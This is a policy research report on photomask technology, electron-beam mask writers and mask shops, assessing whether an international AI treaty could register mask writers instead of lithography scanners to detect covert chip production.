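# Photomask writers and mask shops in an AI treaty: would registering them work better than registering lithography scanners?

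## What is a photomask, and why would an AI treaty keep track of it?

A photomask, also called a mask or reticle, is a flat plate, today about six inches square, that carries the pattern for one layer of a computer chip. A lithography machine shines light through the plate, or bounces light off it, to print the pattern onto a wafer, the silicon disc that a factory later cuts into chips. A modern processor has dozens of layers, and each needs at least one mask. Like a photographic negative, one expensive mask can make a great many prints.

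Several research groups have proposed agreements under which governments would limit the most powerful AI systems. Training such a system takes thousands of specialised chips, so these agreements depend on knowing where the chips are. Members could not be sure of that if one of them could run a secret chip plant. The usual proposal is to track lithography machines and inspect chip plants. Members could also, or instead, register the machines that make masks, which are fewer than lithography machines, and the workshops that run them.

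### From mask to wafer

A scanner prints the mask's pattern onto the wafer. The plant first coats the wafer with resist, a film that changes chemically where light strikes it. The scanner projects the pattern through lenses or mirrors that shrink it fourfold. It exposes one rectangle of the wafer at a time, called a field, which on a standard machine measures at most 26 by 33 millimetres and holds one very large chip or several small ones. The wafer moves along and the scanner repeats the pattern until fields cover the whole wafer. A chemical bath dissolves part of the resist, and the plant etches the wafer or adds material through the gaps. The plant then strips off the remaining resist, applies a fresh coat and loads the next mask.

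A leading-edge wafer goes through more than 60 of these lithography layers, each with a unique mask, according to SemiAnalysis' *the dark side of the semiconductor*. All the masks for one chip design in one manufacturing process make up its mask set, and they have to line up with one another almost perfectly. Cadence, which sells chip-design software, has described a process that allows an alignment error of at most 2.5 nanometres (nm, billionths of a metre) between masks.

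Deep ultraviolet (DUV) scanners use light with wavelengths of 193 nm and longer, which passes through the mask. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) scanners use 13.5 nm light. Glass absorbs it, so these scanners use mirrors and masks that reflect the light. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of EUV scanners. AnandTech's *Early TSMC 5nm Test Chip Yields 80%, HVM Coming in H1 2020* gives speeds of 175 wafers per hour per mask for an EUV machine and 300 for a DUV machine. At those rated speeds, which real plants may not reach, a chip with 75 masks, 15 of them EUV, needs about 17 minutes of scanner time per wafer.

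One mask is used to expose many thousands of wafers, as *Semiconductor Technology from A to Z* explains. A flaw on the mask recurs on every chip, so mask makers inspect every mask after writing it and repair single defects with a focused electron or ion beam. A plant that wants twice as many copies of a chip needs about twice the scanner time, but it can keep using the same masks until they wear out.

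### How many masks one chip needs

Chipmakers' names for their processes, such as "7 nm", "5 nm" and "3 nm", label generations and no longer measure anything on the chip. In the 7 nm process of TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, tightly packed wires repeat every 40 nm, according to chip-industry analyst Scotten Jones on SemiWiki. One exposure with 193 nm light cannot print wires that close together, so a chip plant splits the pattern over two or more masks and prints the parts in turn, which is called multiple patterning. In its simplest form, described in another SemiWiki article, the plant exposes and etches the wafer with one mask, then repeats both steps with a second mask whose features fall between those of the first, which halves the spacing. EUV light can print many of the same layers in one exposure.

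At an engineering conference in December 2019, TSMC showed a bar chart of mask counts relative to its 16 nm process, without absolute numbers. Analysts have estimated the actual counts, but their results differ mostly because they assume different numbers for 16 nm. WikiChip's *TSMC Details 5 nm* measured the bars at 1.45 for 7 nm and 1.35 for 5 nm and multiplied them by an assumed 60 masks for 16 nm. Jones's lower estimates imply a starting point nearer 54 (my calculation). AnandTech also started from 60 but got more masks for 7 nm, and Cadence relied partly on TSMC's remarks about how many DUV layers EUV replaces.

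| Estimate | 7 nm, DUV only | 5 nm, with EUV | 5 nm, had TSMC not used EUV |
|---|---|---|---|
| SemiWiki | 78 | 70 | no figure |
| WikiChip | about 87 | about 81 | about 115 |
| AnandTech | 90–95 | 75–80 | over 110 |
| Cadence | no figure | about 75 | over 100 |

A 7 nm-class chip made with DUV scanners takes 78 to 95 masks, and a 5 nm-class chip made with EUV takes 70 to 81, of which Jones estimated that about 15 were EUV masks. TSMC claimed in its paper that each EUV layer replaced more than four DUV layers, but its presenter said more than three. The estimates fit the presenter's figure better, since they imply that 15 EUV masks replace about 48 or 49 others.

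Nvidia says its H100 AI processor requires 89 masks, Electronic Design reported. TSMC makes the H100 on a 5 nm-family process with EUV, and 89 is above all four estimates for 5 nm with EUV, most likely because the estimates describe a basic version of the process and a large processor adds options to it. The number varies by chip and can exceed 100, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Tackles Chipmaking Process, Claims 40X Speed Up with cuLitho*. A range of 70 to 89 masks is safer for a 5 nm-class AI chip. The EUV share grows again at 3 nm, with TSMC projecting EUV for more than 20 layers, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML and TSMC Reveal More Details About 3nm Process Technology*.

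In a 2016 talk, the chief technology officer of the chip designer AMD put the price of a mask set at about $2 million for a 28 nm process and $8–10 million for 7 nm, according to a course handout by Baas, of the University of California, Davis. These figures are old, and they are small next to the price of a chip plant, so the cost of masks would not deter a government that had decided to build a secret plant.

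A country without EUV scanners needs more masks to make the same chip. Chinese manufacturers already have a 7 nm-class process that uses only DUV scanners, and a SemiWiki article cites a 2023 conference paper in which Chinese groups considered as many as six masks for a single layer to reach 5 nm. A treaty that tracked only EUV scanners would miss a plant like this, but the plant would order more masks per design than TSMC does.

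### Why a mask set belongs to one process

Engineers make the pattern on a mask different from the one they want on the chip, to compensate for blurring. Light spreads as it passes an edge, and when the features are smaller than the wavelength, the spreading blurs the image badly. Corners come out round, the ends of lines pull back, and a line with close neighbours prints at a different width from the same line standing alone. Engineers therefore thicken parts of lines and add small blocks to corners, so that the blurred image lands on the wafer in roughly the right shape. This is called optical proximity correction, or OPC.

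Software draws the mask pattern using a model of the whole printing process, which covers the scanner's optics, the shape of its light source, the chemistry of the resist and the etching step. It simulates what a trial mask would print, compares the result with the intended shape, moves the edges and simulates again. Inverse lithography, the most elaborate version, calculates the mask backwards from the desired result. The mask it produces has curved outlines (*Semiconductor Technology from A to Z*) that no longer resemble what the designer drew.

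The computation for a typical mask set takes 30 million or more hours of processor time, according to NVIDIA (2024). Electronic Design reports the company's claim that a single mask can take up to half a month on ordinary processors. Nvidia sells the hardware it wants chipmakers to use instead, so its figures may reflect something close to the worst case. But TSMC has adopted Nvidia's software for production, which suggests the burden is real.

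The model is the important part for a treaty. Engineers calibrate it by printing test patterns in their own plant and measuring the results, so the corrections fit that plant's resist, etching and scanners. The corrections become outdated when the process changes. AnandTech's *NVIDIA's cuLitho to Speed Up Computational Lithography for 2nm and Beyond* reports Nvidia's statement, made when it launched the software, that a change in a plant's process often requires revising the OPC. Even a move between closely related processes requires new masks. TSMC offers customers an easy path from its 7 nm process to N6, on which the chip keeps its size. The customer still has to release the design to the mask makers a second time, and the new set contains fewer masks.

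The way the correction works implies that a secret plant could not just borrow masks from a declared one. The chip design can be sent as a computer file, but masks made for another company's process would print badly, if they printed a working chip at all. The secret plant would therefore need its own set, written by someone with a suitable machine. However, a secret plant that copied a declared process closely, down to the scanner models and the resist, could perhaps use duplicates of the declared plant's masks. Cadence notes that each EUV scanner differs slightly because of imperfections in its optics, which would make the copying harder, though large chipmakers deal with the same differences among their own machines every day.

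### What the treaty proposals would monitor

AI treaties concentrate on hardware because chips are physical objects. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, states that this makes chips easier to place under verifiable control than data and algorithms, the other crucial inputs to AI. Once a treaty limits what members may do with AI chips, each member needs some assurance that the others have declared all of theirs, including any they make later.

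The most detailed draft treaty provisions on chip production come from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants governments to halt work towards superhuman AI. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would prohibit the largest training runs and move any group of chips with more computing capacity than 16 H100s into declared, monitored sites. Under Article VI, a technical body answerable to a council that begins with the United States and China would monitor AI chip plants and "key inputs to chip production". The body's inspectors would follow each chip from fabrication through testing and packaging to its installation at a declared site. AI chip production would stop wherever monitoring is impossible. Transfers of chipmaking equipment between members would need the council's unanimous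 consent, and transfers to non-members would face a presumption of denial.

It is unclear whether masks fall under these rules. Article II defines AI chip manufacturing equipment with a list that runs from lithography, deposition and etching to measurement, testing and advanced packaging. The list omits mask-making tools, but it is explicitly open and a later annex could add them. Article VI and its notes do not mention masks either. In the notes, the drafters suggest starting with high-bandwidth memory (the fast memory beside an AI processor), the processors themselves, the later assembly steps and "key inputs such as EUV lithography machines". Nearly identical notes on the website of the 2025 book If Anyone Builds It also omit masks.

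The drafters justify this list by arguing that the supply chain is narrow and would be "hard to clandestinely replicate". That is persuasive for EUV scanners, which only one company makes. But they concede that China's domestic supply chain already produces notable AI chips, and the emphasis on EUV is a weakness there because the Chinese 7 nm process doesn't use EUV. Members could extend monitoring to DUV scanners, since the draft uses the general word "lithography", but there are thousands of DUV scanners, and most print ordinary chips for cars, phones and appliances.

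*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024), an earlier report from the same institute, argues for tracking chips through their supply chain rather than searching for secret data centres. Its reasons are that developers may learn to spread training over many small sites, that covert sites may be hard to find, and that few companies make the chips. Inspectors would locate chips at some starting point, for instance by monitoring fabrication plants, and track them from then on. The scheme depends on that starting point, because chips from an undeclared plant would never enter the system. The report's executive summary traces the supply chain back only as far as the plant and does not mention masks.

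*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) considers, among other things, how to verify that no actor has hidden data centres or large scattered collections of AI chips. Its summary proposes six layers of checks: security features inside chips, taps on the networks between chips, sensors that measure such things as power use, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. Taps and sensors have to be installed at a known site, so the useful layers for a secret chip plant would be the last three, which rely on people. Baker and colleagues rate the effectiveness of those three as unclear. The summary doesn't mention masks either.

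Only Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, describe how an inspector might estimate a plant's output. One of their ten methods is to visit chip plants, where inspectors could use the floor area or the number of lithography machines to put an upper bound on how many chips the site can make. The presence of EUV machines would show what kind of chip it can make. Wasil and colleagues note that a plant's manufacturing capacity could be concealed to evade this method. Their paper uses "mask" only as a verb meaning to hide. The method works at sites inspectors can enter, but it does little to help them find sites they don't know about.

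### Three tests for a chokepoint

A chokepoint is a step in a supply chain with few suppliers and no ready substitute. Whether mask making is a better chokepoint to watch than scanning depends on how many machines each step uses and how hard those machines are to replace or hide.

A registry has to be nearly complete to be of much use, which is easier when there are few machines. With a hundred on the list, inspectors can account for each by its serial number and treat a missing one as an alarm. With five thousand, some will always be in transit, in storage or in the hands of a bankrupt owner, and a secret plant that needs a few dozen can hide them among the errors. The count should include every machine that can do the work at the required fineness, even older ones that would do it slowly, since a secret programme with only one or two chip designs can wait.

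Replacement covers every way a state might get around a registered machine, including buying from a maker outside the treaty, building its own, or finding a method that skips the step. These options can change with time. In September 2026 ASML and TSMC launched an industry initiative to move from today's masks to 12-inch ones, with a pilot line due by 2031. Plates of that size would presumably require new writing machines. Treaty members could register each one as it left the factory, but they would have to rewrite the treaty's definitions.

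Size and power use affect how easily equipment can be hidden, but so does dependence on its maker. A mask-writing machine needs spare parts and visiting engineers from its manufacturer, so it is hard to run in secret even in a small building. The masks themselves are much easier to hide. A complete set for an advanced processor is fewer than a hundred plates, and one van could carry it across a border. A registry that listed only the plates would depend on people declaring them honestly, so the proposal worth testing begins with the writing machines and the shops that house them.

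## How are advanced masks written, and which machines can write them?

An electron-beam writer draws the pattern on the finer masks of an advanced set, taking from a few hours to a few days per mask. The rest of the work in a mask shop is preparing plates for the writer and checking the masks it produces. NuFlare Technology of Japan and IMS Nanofabrication of Austria lead the market for machines that write the most demanding masks. A treaty registry would have to cover more than their newest models, because older writers can still make masks for the chips that a secret plant would most plausibly print.

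### From design file to finished plate

After engineers distort the pattern through optical proximity correction, software translates it into instructions for the mask writer. Many electron-beam writers expose the pattern in flashes of simple shapes, so the software divides it into small rectangles and triangles. A curved outline requires a huge number of these pieces. For its newer machines, NuFlare developed a format that describes an outline as a smooth curve with a few control points. The company says this cuts the data for curved patterns to about a tenth.

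The plate arrives as a mask blank. A DUV blank is a slab of very pure quartz glass with a light-blocking film on one face. An EUV blank has dozens of thin layers that together act as a mirror, with an absorbing film on top. The layers have to be even across the whole plate. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC, Samsung, and Intel shore up support with ASML* names two Japanese suppliers of blanks, AGC and Hoya. The blank also needs a coat of resist that reacts to electrons. When IMS tested its machines on curved patterns, Hoya supplied the blanks, coated them with a Fujifilm resist and arranged the etching.

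After writing the mask, the shop bakes the plate, develops the resist and etches the film underneath, much as a chip plant does with a wafer. The developing machine has to be closely matched to the writer. Silicon Semiconductor reported that NuFlare had set up a joint programme with the German equipment maker SUSS MicroTec to tune the two machines together, and that SUSS had by then shipped a little over 30 of its developing systems worldwide.

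The shop then inspects and repairs the mask, and measures whether the lines have the right width and position. These measurements also help keep the writer accurate. According to Silicon Semiconductor, NuFlare planned to calibrate its newest machines with an instrument from the German optics company Zeiss. EUV masks are harder to check because a flaw buried in the mirror may show up only under EUV light. Inspection with that light is called "actinic", and Lasertec of Japan introduced the first actinic machine for patterned masks in 2019. In a survey by the eBeam Initiative (2022), an industry forum for electron-beam technology, 69 percent of respondents expected mask shops to use actinic inspection for EUV production by 2023. Finally, the shop may mount a pellicle, a thin clear membrane that keeps dust far enough from the pattern to be out of focus.

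Blanks and EUV inspection therefore depend on very few suppliers, as writing does. But a lack of either would be less likely to hold up a secret mask shop than the lack of a writer. Blanks are small, so a state could probably stockpile a few hundred before a treaty came into force. A shop without an actinic inspection machine could print a test wafer and look for faults that recur in the same place on every chip, which is slow but possible. A shop without a writer has no comparable way to draw billions of shapes on a plate.

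### Drawing one flash at a time

In the 1990s the American company Etec had 80 to 90 percent of the world market with a machine called MEBES, according to the Semiconductor History Museum of Japan's *Electron Beam Mask Drawing Machine*. Its round beam swept back and forth across the plate, filling in the pattern dot by dot. Finer patterns needed smaller dots, and halving a dot's width quadruples the number needed to fill the same area. A Japanese research association developed the parts for a better kind of machine between 1995 and 1998, and several Japanese firms built them into products, including Toshiba Machine, whose mask-writer business later became NuFlare.

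The new machines were variable-shaped-beam (VSB) writers. The electron gun sends its beam through a square opening, which casts a square image onto a plate with a second opening. Electric fields shift the image so that only part of it passes through the second opening, forming a rectangle or triangle of the size the pattern needs. Lenses shrink this shape onto the resist, exposing it for a tiny fraction of a second in what is called a shot. The machine then blanks the beam, steers it to the next position, waits for the steering electronics to settle and fires again. One shot can cover an area that would have taken the old machines hundreds of dots.

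The writing time is roughly:

write time ≈ number of shots × (dose ÷ current density + settling time) + overhead

The dose is the electric charge the resist needs per unit of area, in microcoulombs per square centimetre (µC/cm²). The current density is the beam's intensity, in amperes per square centimetre. The duration of a flash is the dose divided by the current density. The overhead covers loading, calibration and moving the plate.

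NuFlare designed its EBM-9500 for masks of the 7 nm logic generation, with a current density of 1,200 A/cm². At that density, a resist that needs 75 µC/cm² must be exposed for 62.5 nanoseconds (billionths of a second) at each spot. VSB writers commonly split the dose over two passes to average out small errors, so each flash lasts about 31 nanoseconds. NuFlare once estimated that a multi-beam machine would overtake its VSB writers at 200 billion shots per pass. For a mask with that many shots, the flashes take 3.5 hours over both passes. If the beam needs 50 nanoseconds to settle after each move, which is an assumption and not a published specification, settling adds 5.6 hours, for a total of about 9 hours before overhead.

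Reported times are close to this. *2019 Mask makers' survey conducted by the eBeam Initiative* (Fujimura and Willis, 2019) collected anonymous answers from 11 captive and merchant mask makers, which together made 599,536 masks in the year to June 2019. VSB machines wrote 30 percent of those masks, taking an average of 8.64 hours per mask. The agreement depends partly on the assumed settling time, since 100 nanoseconds would put the example at nearly 15 hours. The average also covers masks of every difficulty, many much simpler than the one in the example.

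The number of shots matters most for the newest masks. With two trillion shots per pass, the same machine would need about 90 hours. NuFlare raised the current density from 70 A/cm² on its EBM-6000 to 1,200 A/cm² on the EBM-9500, but further increases now save less time. Doubling it again would cut only 1.7 hours from the 9-hour example, because the settling time would stay the same. A more intense beam also heats the resist by tens or hundreds of degrees, which changes how the resist responds and makes lines come out at the wrong width. NuFlare's system corrects for this heating while the machine writes, using a computer with more than 100 graphics processors.

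### Drawing with hundreds of thousands of beams

In a multi-beam writer, lenses spread the beam from a single electron source and make it parallel. The beam then strikes an aperture plate, a sheet with a grid of tiny holes that splits it into more than 260,000 beams. Each of these passes through its own hole in a blanking chip, a piece of silicon with a pair of electrodes beside every hole. When the electronics put a voltage across a pair, that beam bends slightly and hits a stopping plate further down. The remaining beams pass through optics that shrink the array by a factor of 200. On NuFlare's MBM-2000 the array measures 82 micrometres across at the mask, which implies that it is about 16 millimetres across at the chip.

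The plate moves under the array and the machine covers it strip by strip. Every spot gets electrons from several beams in turn, so the machine controls the dose at that spot by how long it leaves each beam on. A bare patch of the mask takes as long as a crowded one, since the array has to pass over both, and curved outlines cost no extra time. The basic formula is:

write time ≈ area × dose ÷ total current

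NuFlare gives the MBM-2000 a total current of 1.7 microamperes. For a writing area of 104 by 130 millimetres and a resist that needs 130 µC/cm², the formula gives 2.9 hours. NuFlare's figure for that job is 8.7 hours, three times as long. Part of the gap probably comes from dose control, because the machine has to dwell at each position long enough for the spots that need the most electrons, while the formula assumes that the full current is always in use. NuFlare's figures support this, since raising the dose from 130 to 150 µC/cm² adds 0.8 hours, where the formula predicts about 0.4. The stage also loses time turning round at the end of each strip. The formula therefore gives a lower limit on the writing time.

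Data transfer can also limit writing speed. With a sensitive resist, the beams finish exposing a spot before the blanking chip has received its next instructions, so a stronger beam would not help. NuFlare's first multi-beam model, the MBM-1000, sent data to the chip at 300 gigabits per second, which would come to about 1.6 petabytes over a 12-hour job.

Mask makers have moved to resists that need more electrons, even though these take longer to write, because a higher dose gives smoother edges. Electrons land at random, and when few land on a spot, chance variation makes edges rough. At 30 µC/cm², the dose of an older process that NuFlare tested, a square 16 nm wide receives about 480 electrons on average, with a typical random variation of 4.6 percent. At 130 µC/cm², it receives about 2,100, and the variation drops to 2.2 percent.

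Higher doses have offset most of the gains from better machines, so a survey figure from 2020 is less out of date than it looks. *Recent progress of multi-beam mask writer MBM-3000* (Aibara, Matsumoto and colleagues, 2024) describes a model with twice as many beams as its predecessor, each 12 nm wide instead of 16. IMS's latest machine has 590,000 beams, according to *Electron Multibeam Mask Writing for Leading-Edge Chip Manufacturing* (Trojer, Löschner and Platzgummer, 2026). IMS designed that generation to handle much less sensitive resists with writing times close to those of the previous one. NuFlare's newest, the MBM-4000, has 500,000 beams and places features to within 1.1 nm. It went on sale in 2025 for chips of the 1.4 nm generation, according to *Received Excellence Award at 'Semiconductor of the Year 2026'* (PR Times, 2026).

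In that survey, multi-beam jobs averaged about 12 hours and VSB jobs about 8, according to Semiconductor Engineering (2020). A panel of mask specialists cautioned that this does not mean multi-beam machines are slower, because shops give them the hardest plates, some of which would take days on a VSB writer.

### A year's output from one machine

A year has 8,760 hours. Suppose a writer spends 80 percent of them writing and loses the rest to maintenance, calibration and gaps between jobs. That percentage is an assumption, but an expensive machine in a busy shop would have to come near it to pay for itself. Some plates also fail. Fujimura and Willis reported that about 94 percent of all masks were good, but only 74 percent of EUV masks. If a shop has to write each failed plate again, the output is:

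| | VSB writer, DUV masks | Multi-beam writer, DUV masks | Multi-beam writer, EUV masks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours per plate (surveys) | 8.64 | 12 | 12 |
| Plates written per year | 811 | 584 | 584 |
| Share that are good (2019) | 94% | 94% | 74% |
| Good masks per year | about 760 | about 550 | about 430 |

If a multi-beam writer took the 8.7 hours per mask that NuFlare quotes, it would make about 600 good EUV masks a year instead of 430. Mask makers have also probably improved their EUV yield since 2019. A reasonable estimate for one machine is 400 to 800 advanced masks a year.

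By the same arithmetic, one VSB writer would need five to seven weeks to make the 78 to 95 masks for a 7 nm-class chip printed with DUV light. A multi-beam writer would need seven to nine weeks for a 5 nm-class set of 70 to 89 masks, 15 of them EUV. Commercial shops finish sooner because they spread a set over several machines. A new secret plant would take longer to start up because it would also need test masks to calibrate its correction software, and probably revised versions of some masks after errors appeared in the first chips.

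A commercial mask industry needs many writers because its customers order thousands of designs, but a secret programme with one AI chip design needs only one writer for part of a year. A registry that listed 99 percent of writers could therefore still miss the one that such a programme used.

### Which machine can make which mask

Laser writers draw with light, which limits how fine their patterns can be. They must have made most of the masks in the 2019 survey that did not come from VSB writers, since multi-beam machines were still rare. They make masks for mature chips, but they can also do some of the work for advanced ones. Nanosystem Solutions, which sells laser writers, recommends them for the second writing step on phase-shift masks for advanced chips. These masks shift the phase of some of the light to sharpen the image, and the second step only has to open up fairly large areas.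 Laser writers can probably also write the masks for an advanced chip's coarsest layers. A registry restricted to electron-beam machines would therefore miss some of the masks in a set, but a plant can't print a working chip without the fine masks, which need electron-beam machines.

VSB machines can write those fine layers for 7 nm-class chips made without EUV. When NuFlare's engineers described the EBM-9500, they expected DUV scanners with multiple patterning to keep printing most layers. They also expected shot counts for the less critical layers to stay manageable, because DUV light can't resolve anything finer. Chinese manufacturers used multiple patterning to reach 7 nm. It also puts less of the pattern on each mask, which suits VSB machines because they write one flash at a time.

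Mask shops switch to multi-beam writers when patterns become very dense or very curved. Matsumoto, Inoue and colleagues (2018), in *Multibeam mask writer MBM-1000*, found that NuFlare's first multi-beam machine wrote faster than the older EBM-9500 only above 500 billion shots per pass. IMS has since released the MBMW-100 Flex for the 32 nm to 10 nm chip generations, and says it writes a mask in three to five hours whatever the pattern.

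Multi-beam machines would also help a country without EUV scanners. In Semiconductor Engineering's *eBeam Initiative At SPIE ALP 2026* (2026), Mike Hadsell, chief operating officer of the merchant mask maker Tekscend Photomask, argues that masks with curved shapes extend the life of DUV equipment and give a chipmaker advanced capability without investing in EUV. He counts such masks among the reasons to buy multi-beam writers.

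Mask specialists often say that production EUV masks need multi-beam writers. Aki Fujimura runs D2S, the company that manages the eBeam Initiative. In the Initiative's 2022 announcement, he said, "Practically speaking, production EUV masks are all being written by multi-beam writers." That is good evidence of what mask shops do. Fujimura has an interest in the technology, but mask makers could easily have contradicted him, and nobody had a motive to hide a cheaper method.

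The industry's use of multi-beam writers for EUV masks is weak evidence that no other machine could write them. NuFlare adapted its EBM-6000, a VSB writer several generations older than the EBM-9500, to write EUV masks for development work. Its engineers have written that the industry mainly used VSB writers down to the 5 nm generation and multi-beam writers beyond it, though IMS says its own multi-beam machines write EUV production masks for 7 nm. When the eBeam Initiative asked industry figures in July 2020 why companies bought multi-beam writers, the top answer was more throughput for EUV masks, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *how do multi beam mask writers enable curvilinear shapes on photomasks*. A buyer with few masks to make could do without that throughput.

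A better argument that multi-beam writers are necessary rests on resolution. Chip designers add assist features to a mask, thin lines beside the real ones that sharpen the image without printing themselves. Semiconductor Engineering reported in 2020 that Emily Gallagher of the Belgian research centre Imec saw no option but multi-beam writers for assist features under 30 nm wide. A plant that used a VSB writer could make the assist features larger or leave them out, but printing would be less reliable and more chips would be faulty. A government that mainly wanted secrecy might accept that, though a commercial chipmaker wouldn't.

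The longer writing time would not stop such a government either. Trojer and colleagues, who work for IMS, say their machines write 2 nm-generation EUV masks more than ten times as fast as VSB writers. The gap is probably smaller for 5 nm masks because the patterns are simpler. But even if a VSB writer were ten times slower than a multi-beam writer on those masks, each plate would take five days, and the 15 EUV masks of a 5 nm chip would take about four months with the yield and availability assumed above. The yield would probably be lower than assumed, since the beam drifts and the resist changes chemically over such a long job. Writing masks this way would make little commercial sense, but it would be feasible for a secret project that had an EUV scanner.

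A registry that listed only multi-beam writers would be short and easy to check, but it would leave out the VSB writers best suited to a secret 7 nm plant. Such a plant would be unlikely to have an EUV scanner, and plants without one can most easily manage with a VSB writer. Extending the list to VSB machines of roughly the EBM-9500's class would close most of that gap, and adding the previous model, the EBM-9000, would be prudent. NuFlare built the EBM-9000 for the 11 nm logic generation, with a current density of 800 A/cm². It would draw a 7 nm-class mask more slowly and less accurately, but perhaps well enough.

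### Parts that wear out

The blanking chip is the part of a multi-beam machine that is hardest to get from anyone but the maker. It combines custom electronics with hundreds of thousands of tiny holes and electrodes, so no ordinary supplier could replace it. The chip sits in the path of the beam. Electrons at their full energy of 50 kiloelectronvolts produce X-rays when they strike the plate, and X-rays damage the electronics. For this reason IMS, one of the two makers, sends the electrons through the chip at a tenth of that energy and accelerates them afterwards. NuFlare, the other maker, accelerates them to full energy before they reach the chip.

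IMS reports that the chips in its machines last more than two and a half years on average, and that some last more than five and a half. NuFlare reported in 2023 that its chips had run stably for more than a year at customers' sites, and they may last longer. It also argues that stray electric charge disturbs a fast beam less than a slow one. Each company was promoting its own design. NuFlare gives a lifetime of one year for the bright electron source in its MBM-2000PLUS.

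VSB writers have no blanking chip. Their main wearing part is the cathode, the heated tip that emits the electrons. NuFlare told Sangyo Times around 2011 that a brighter cathode has a shorter life. Many VSB writers use cathodes made of lanthanum hexaboride crystal, as do some microscopes. A state that lost access to NuFlare could probably find or make a substitute cathode more easily than it could copy a blanking chip. The steering amplifiers and correction software would be harder to replace.

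Wear only loosely limits how long a writer can run without its maker. At two months of writing per mask set, a blanking chip that lasted one year would write about six sets, and a secret programme might need only one or two. The reported lifetimes come from machines maintained by their makers, and IMS credits its longest-lived chips partly to scheduled maintenance. Without that care, a writer would drift out of calibration or break down sooner. Even so, a state that bought spare chips before joining a treaty could keep a machine going for years, so service records would be more useful for detecting a long-running programme than a short one.

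### Larger plates in the 2030s

The larger plates in the ASML and TSMC initiative are meant for the newest EUV scanners, called High-NA. These scanners print finer detail, but their optics shrink the pattern eightfold in one direction and fourfold in the other. A six-inch mask therefore prints a field of only 26 by 16.5 millimetres, half the usual size. A large chip needs two exposures that must line up exactly at the seam, which Tom's Hardware says cuts a scanner's output from up to 175 wafers an hour to about 125. The new plates would measure 6 by 12 inches and restore the full field. The largest AI processors would benefit most, while ordinary computer chips mostly fit in the half field.

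The change has broad support. ASML (2026) announced on 8 September that Samsung would join the initiative, and says Intel has championed the large format for more than three years. TSMC expects High-NA scanners that use the larger masks to enter production by 2033, two years after the planned pilot line. Companies will begin High-NA production with six-inch masks, and the two formats will then run side by side.

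The larger area would roughly double the time a multi-beam writer needs for each plate, if the dose and the current stayed the same. By the formula, an 8.7-hour job would take more than 17 hours, so makers will want stronger beams as well as bigger stages. Mask shops would also need new or modified equipment for etching, inspection and cleaning. Even if a treaty registered every new writer on delivery, the existing six-inch machines would remain in service and could still make every mask that a 7 nm or 5 nm chip requires.

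## How many mask writers and mask shops are there, and who owns them?

Rough estimates suggest that the world has between 140 and 330 electron-beam writers able to draw the fine masks of an advanced chip, and that about ten companies own most of them. These estimates come from company filings, press releases, an industry survey and summaries of expensive market reports, because no public list of mask writers exists. The makers of the machines don't publish how many they have sold, and chipmakers rarely disclose which machines their mask shops have. A registry of writers would be much shorter than one of all the scanners in chip plants, which number several thousand, but not much shorter than one of EUV scanners, of which there are about 300.

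### The companies that build the writers

IMS Nanofabrication began in Vienna in 1985, planning to build a machine that would print wafers with ions. After the chip industry settled on EUV light instead in 2001, IMS turned to writing with many electron beams, according to its company history. Intel first invested in 2009. IMS then formed a consortium with Intel, TSMC and two independent mask makers, Dai Nippon Printing (DNP) of Japan and Photronics of the United States, and delivered two test machines to its partners. It has sold production machines since 2016.

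Intel still controls IMS. According to Intel's *Form 10-K*, the annual report it files with the US securities regulator, outside investors held 32 percent of IMS at the end of 2025 as a result of share sales in 2023. Bain Capital, an American investment firm, bought about 20 percent, and TSMC bought about 10 percent. Intel and TSMC are also two of IMS's most important customers.

The US government also has an indirect interest in IMS through Intel. Intel issued 275 million shares to the Department of Commerce in August 2025, about 5.5 percent of the shares outstanding the following January. Nvidia bought another 215 million Intel shares in December. A treaty body would need sales and service records from IMS to check its registry, and Chinese negotiators could fairly ask how independent those records were.

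NuFlare split off from Toshiba Machine in August 2002, according to *わが社の歴史* (2015), a company history in SEAJ Journal, the magazine of Japan's semiconductor equipment association. Toshiba took full ownership in 2020 after defeating a rival bid from Hoya, which supplies mask blanks. If Hoya had won, one company would have been a leader in both blanks and writers. A group led by the investment firm Japan Industrial Partners took Toshiba private in 2023. NuFlare also builds mask inspection machines, so its service records could cover two of the main tools in a mask shop.

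JEOL, a Japanese company, sells its own VSB writers, mostly for less demanding masks. It also supplies the platform on which IMS built its first commercial multi-beam machine. Asia Electronics Industry's *Multi-Beam Mask Writer Cuts Tact Time of IC Process* presents the MBMW series as a JEOL product, but MBMW is IMS's line, which the two companies developed together. A registry that added up each company's declared sales could count these machines twice.

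Laser writers come from more companies. Applied Materials, an American equipment maker, entered the business by buying Etec in 2000. Mycronic of Sweden is the easiest to track because it announces orders individually. In January 2026 it reported an order from a new customer in Asia for one of its SLX machines, worth $5–7 million, with delivery planned for the first quarter, according to I-Connect007. Mycronic didn't name the customer, but an analyst could still compile a fair count of its sales from such announcements. Mycronic also makes Prexision writers for the much larger masks used to make display screens, which a chip registry could ignore.

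### Who runs the mask shops

A captive mask shop belongs to a chipmaker and mostly serves the chipmaker's own plants, while a merchant shop sells masks to other companies. Both kinds own advanced writers.

Intel publishes more about its captive mask shops than most chipmakers do. Intel (2026) says it makes masks in Santa Clara, California, and Hillsboro, Oregon, for chip generations from 32 nm to 1.4 nm, including EUV and High-NA masks. These two sites supply chip plants in Oregon, Arizona, Ireland and Israel, so masks for the Irish plant routinely cross the Atlantic, and an inspector there would not expect a mask shop nearby. Intel gives its output only as "thousands of masks". If that means 2,000 to 10,000 a year, and one writer makes 400 to 800 good advanced masks a year, Intel needs between 3 and 25 writers.

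In 2026 Intel also broke ground on another mask building in Santa Clara, where it will eventually make EUV masks, according to LaPedus's *Intel Expands Photomask Operations*. At 107,000 square feet (about 10,000 square metres), the building will be about the size of a large supermarket and serve one of the biggest companies in the industry. A secret shop with one writer would need far less room.

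| Company | Type | Mask sites | EUV masks |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC | captive | Taiwan | yes |
| Samsung | captive | South Korea | yes |
| SK hynix | captive | South Korea | yes |
| Intel | captive | United States (2 sites) | yes |
| Micron | captive | United States | probably |
| SMIC | captive | China | no |
| DNP | merchant | Japan, plus joint ventures in Taiwan and China | yes |
| Tekscend | merchant | 8 plants in Asia, Europe and the United States | yes |
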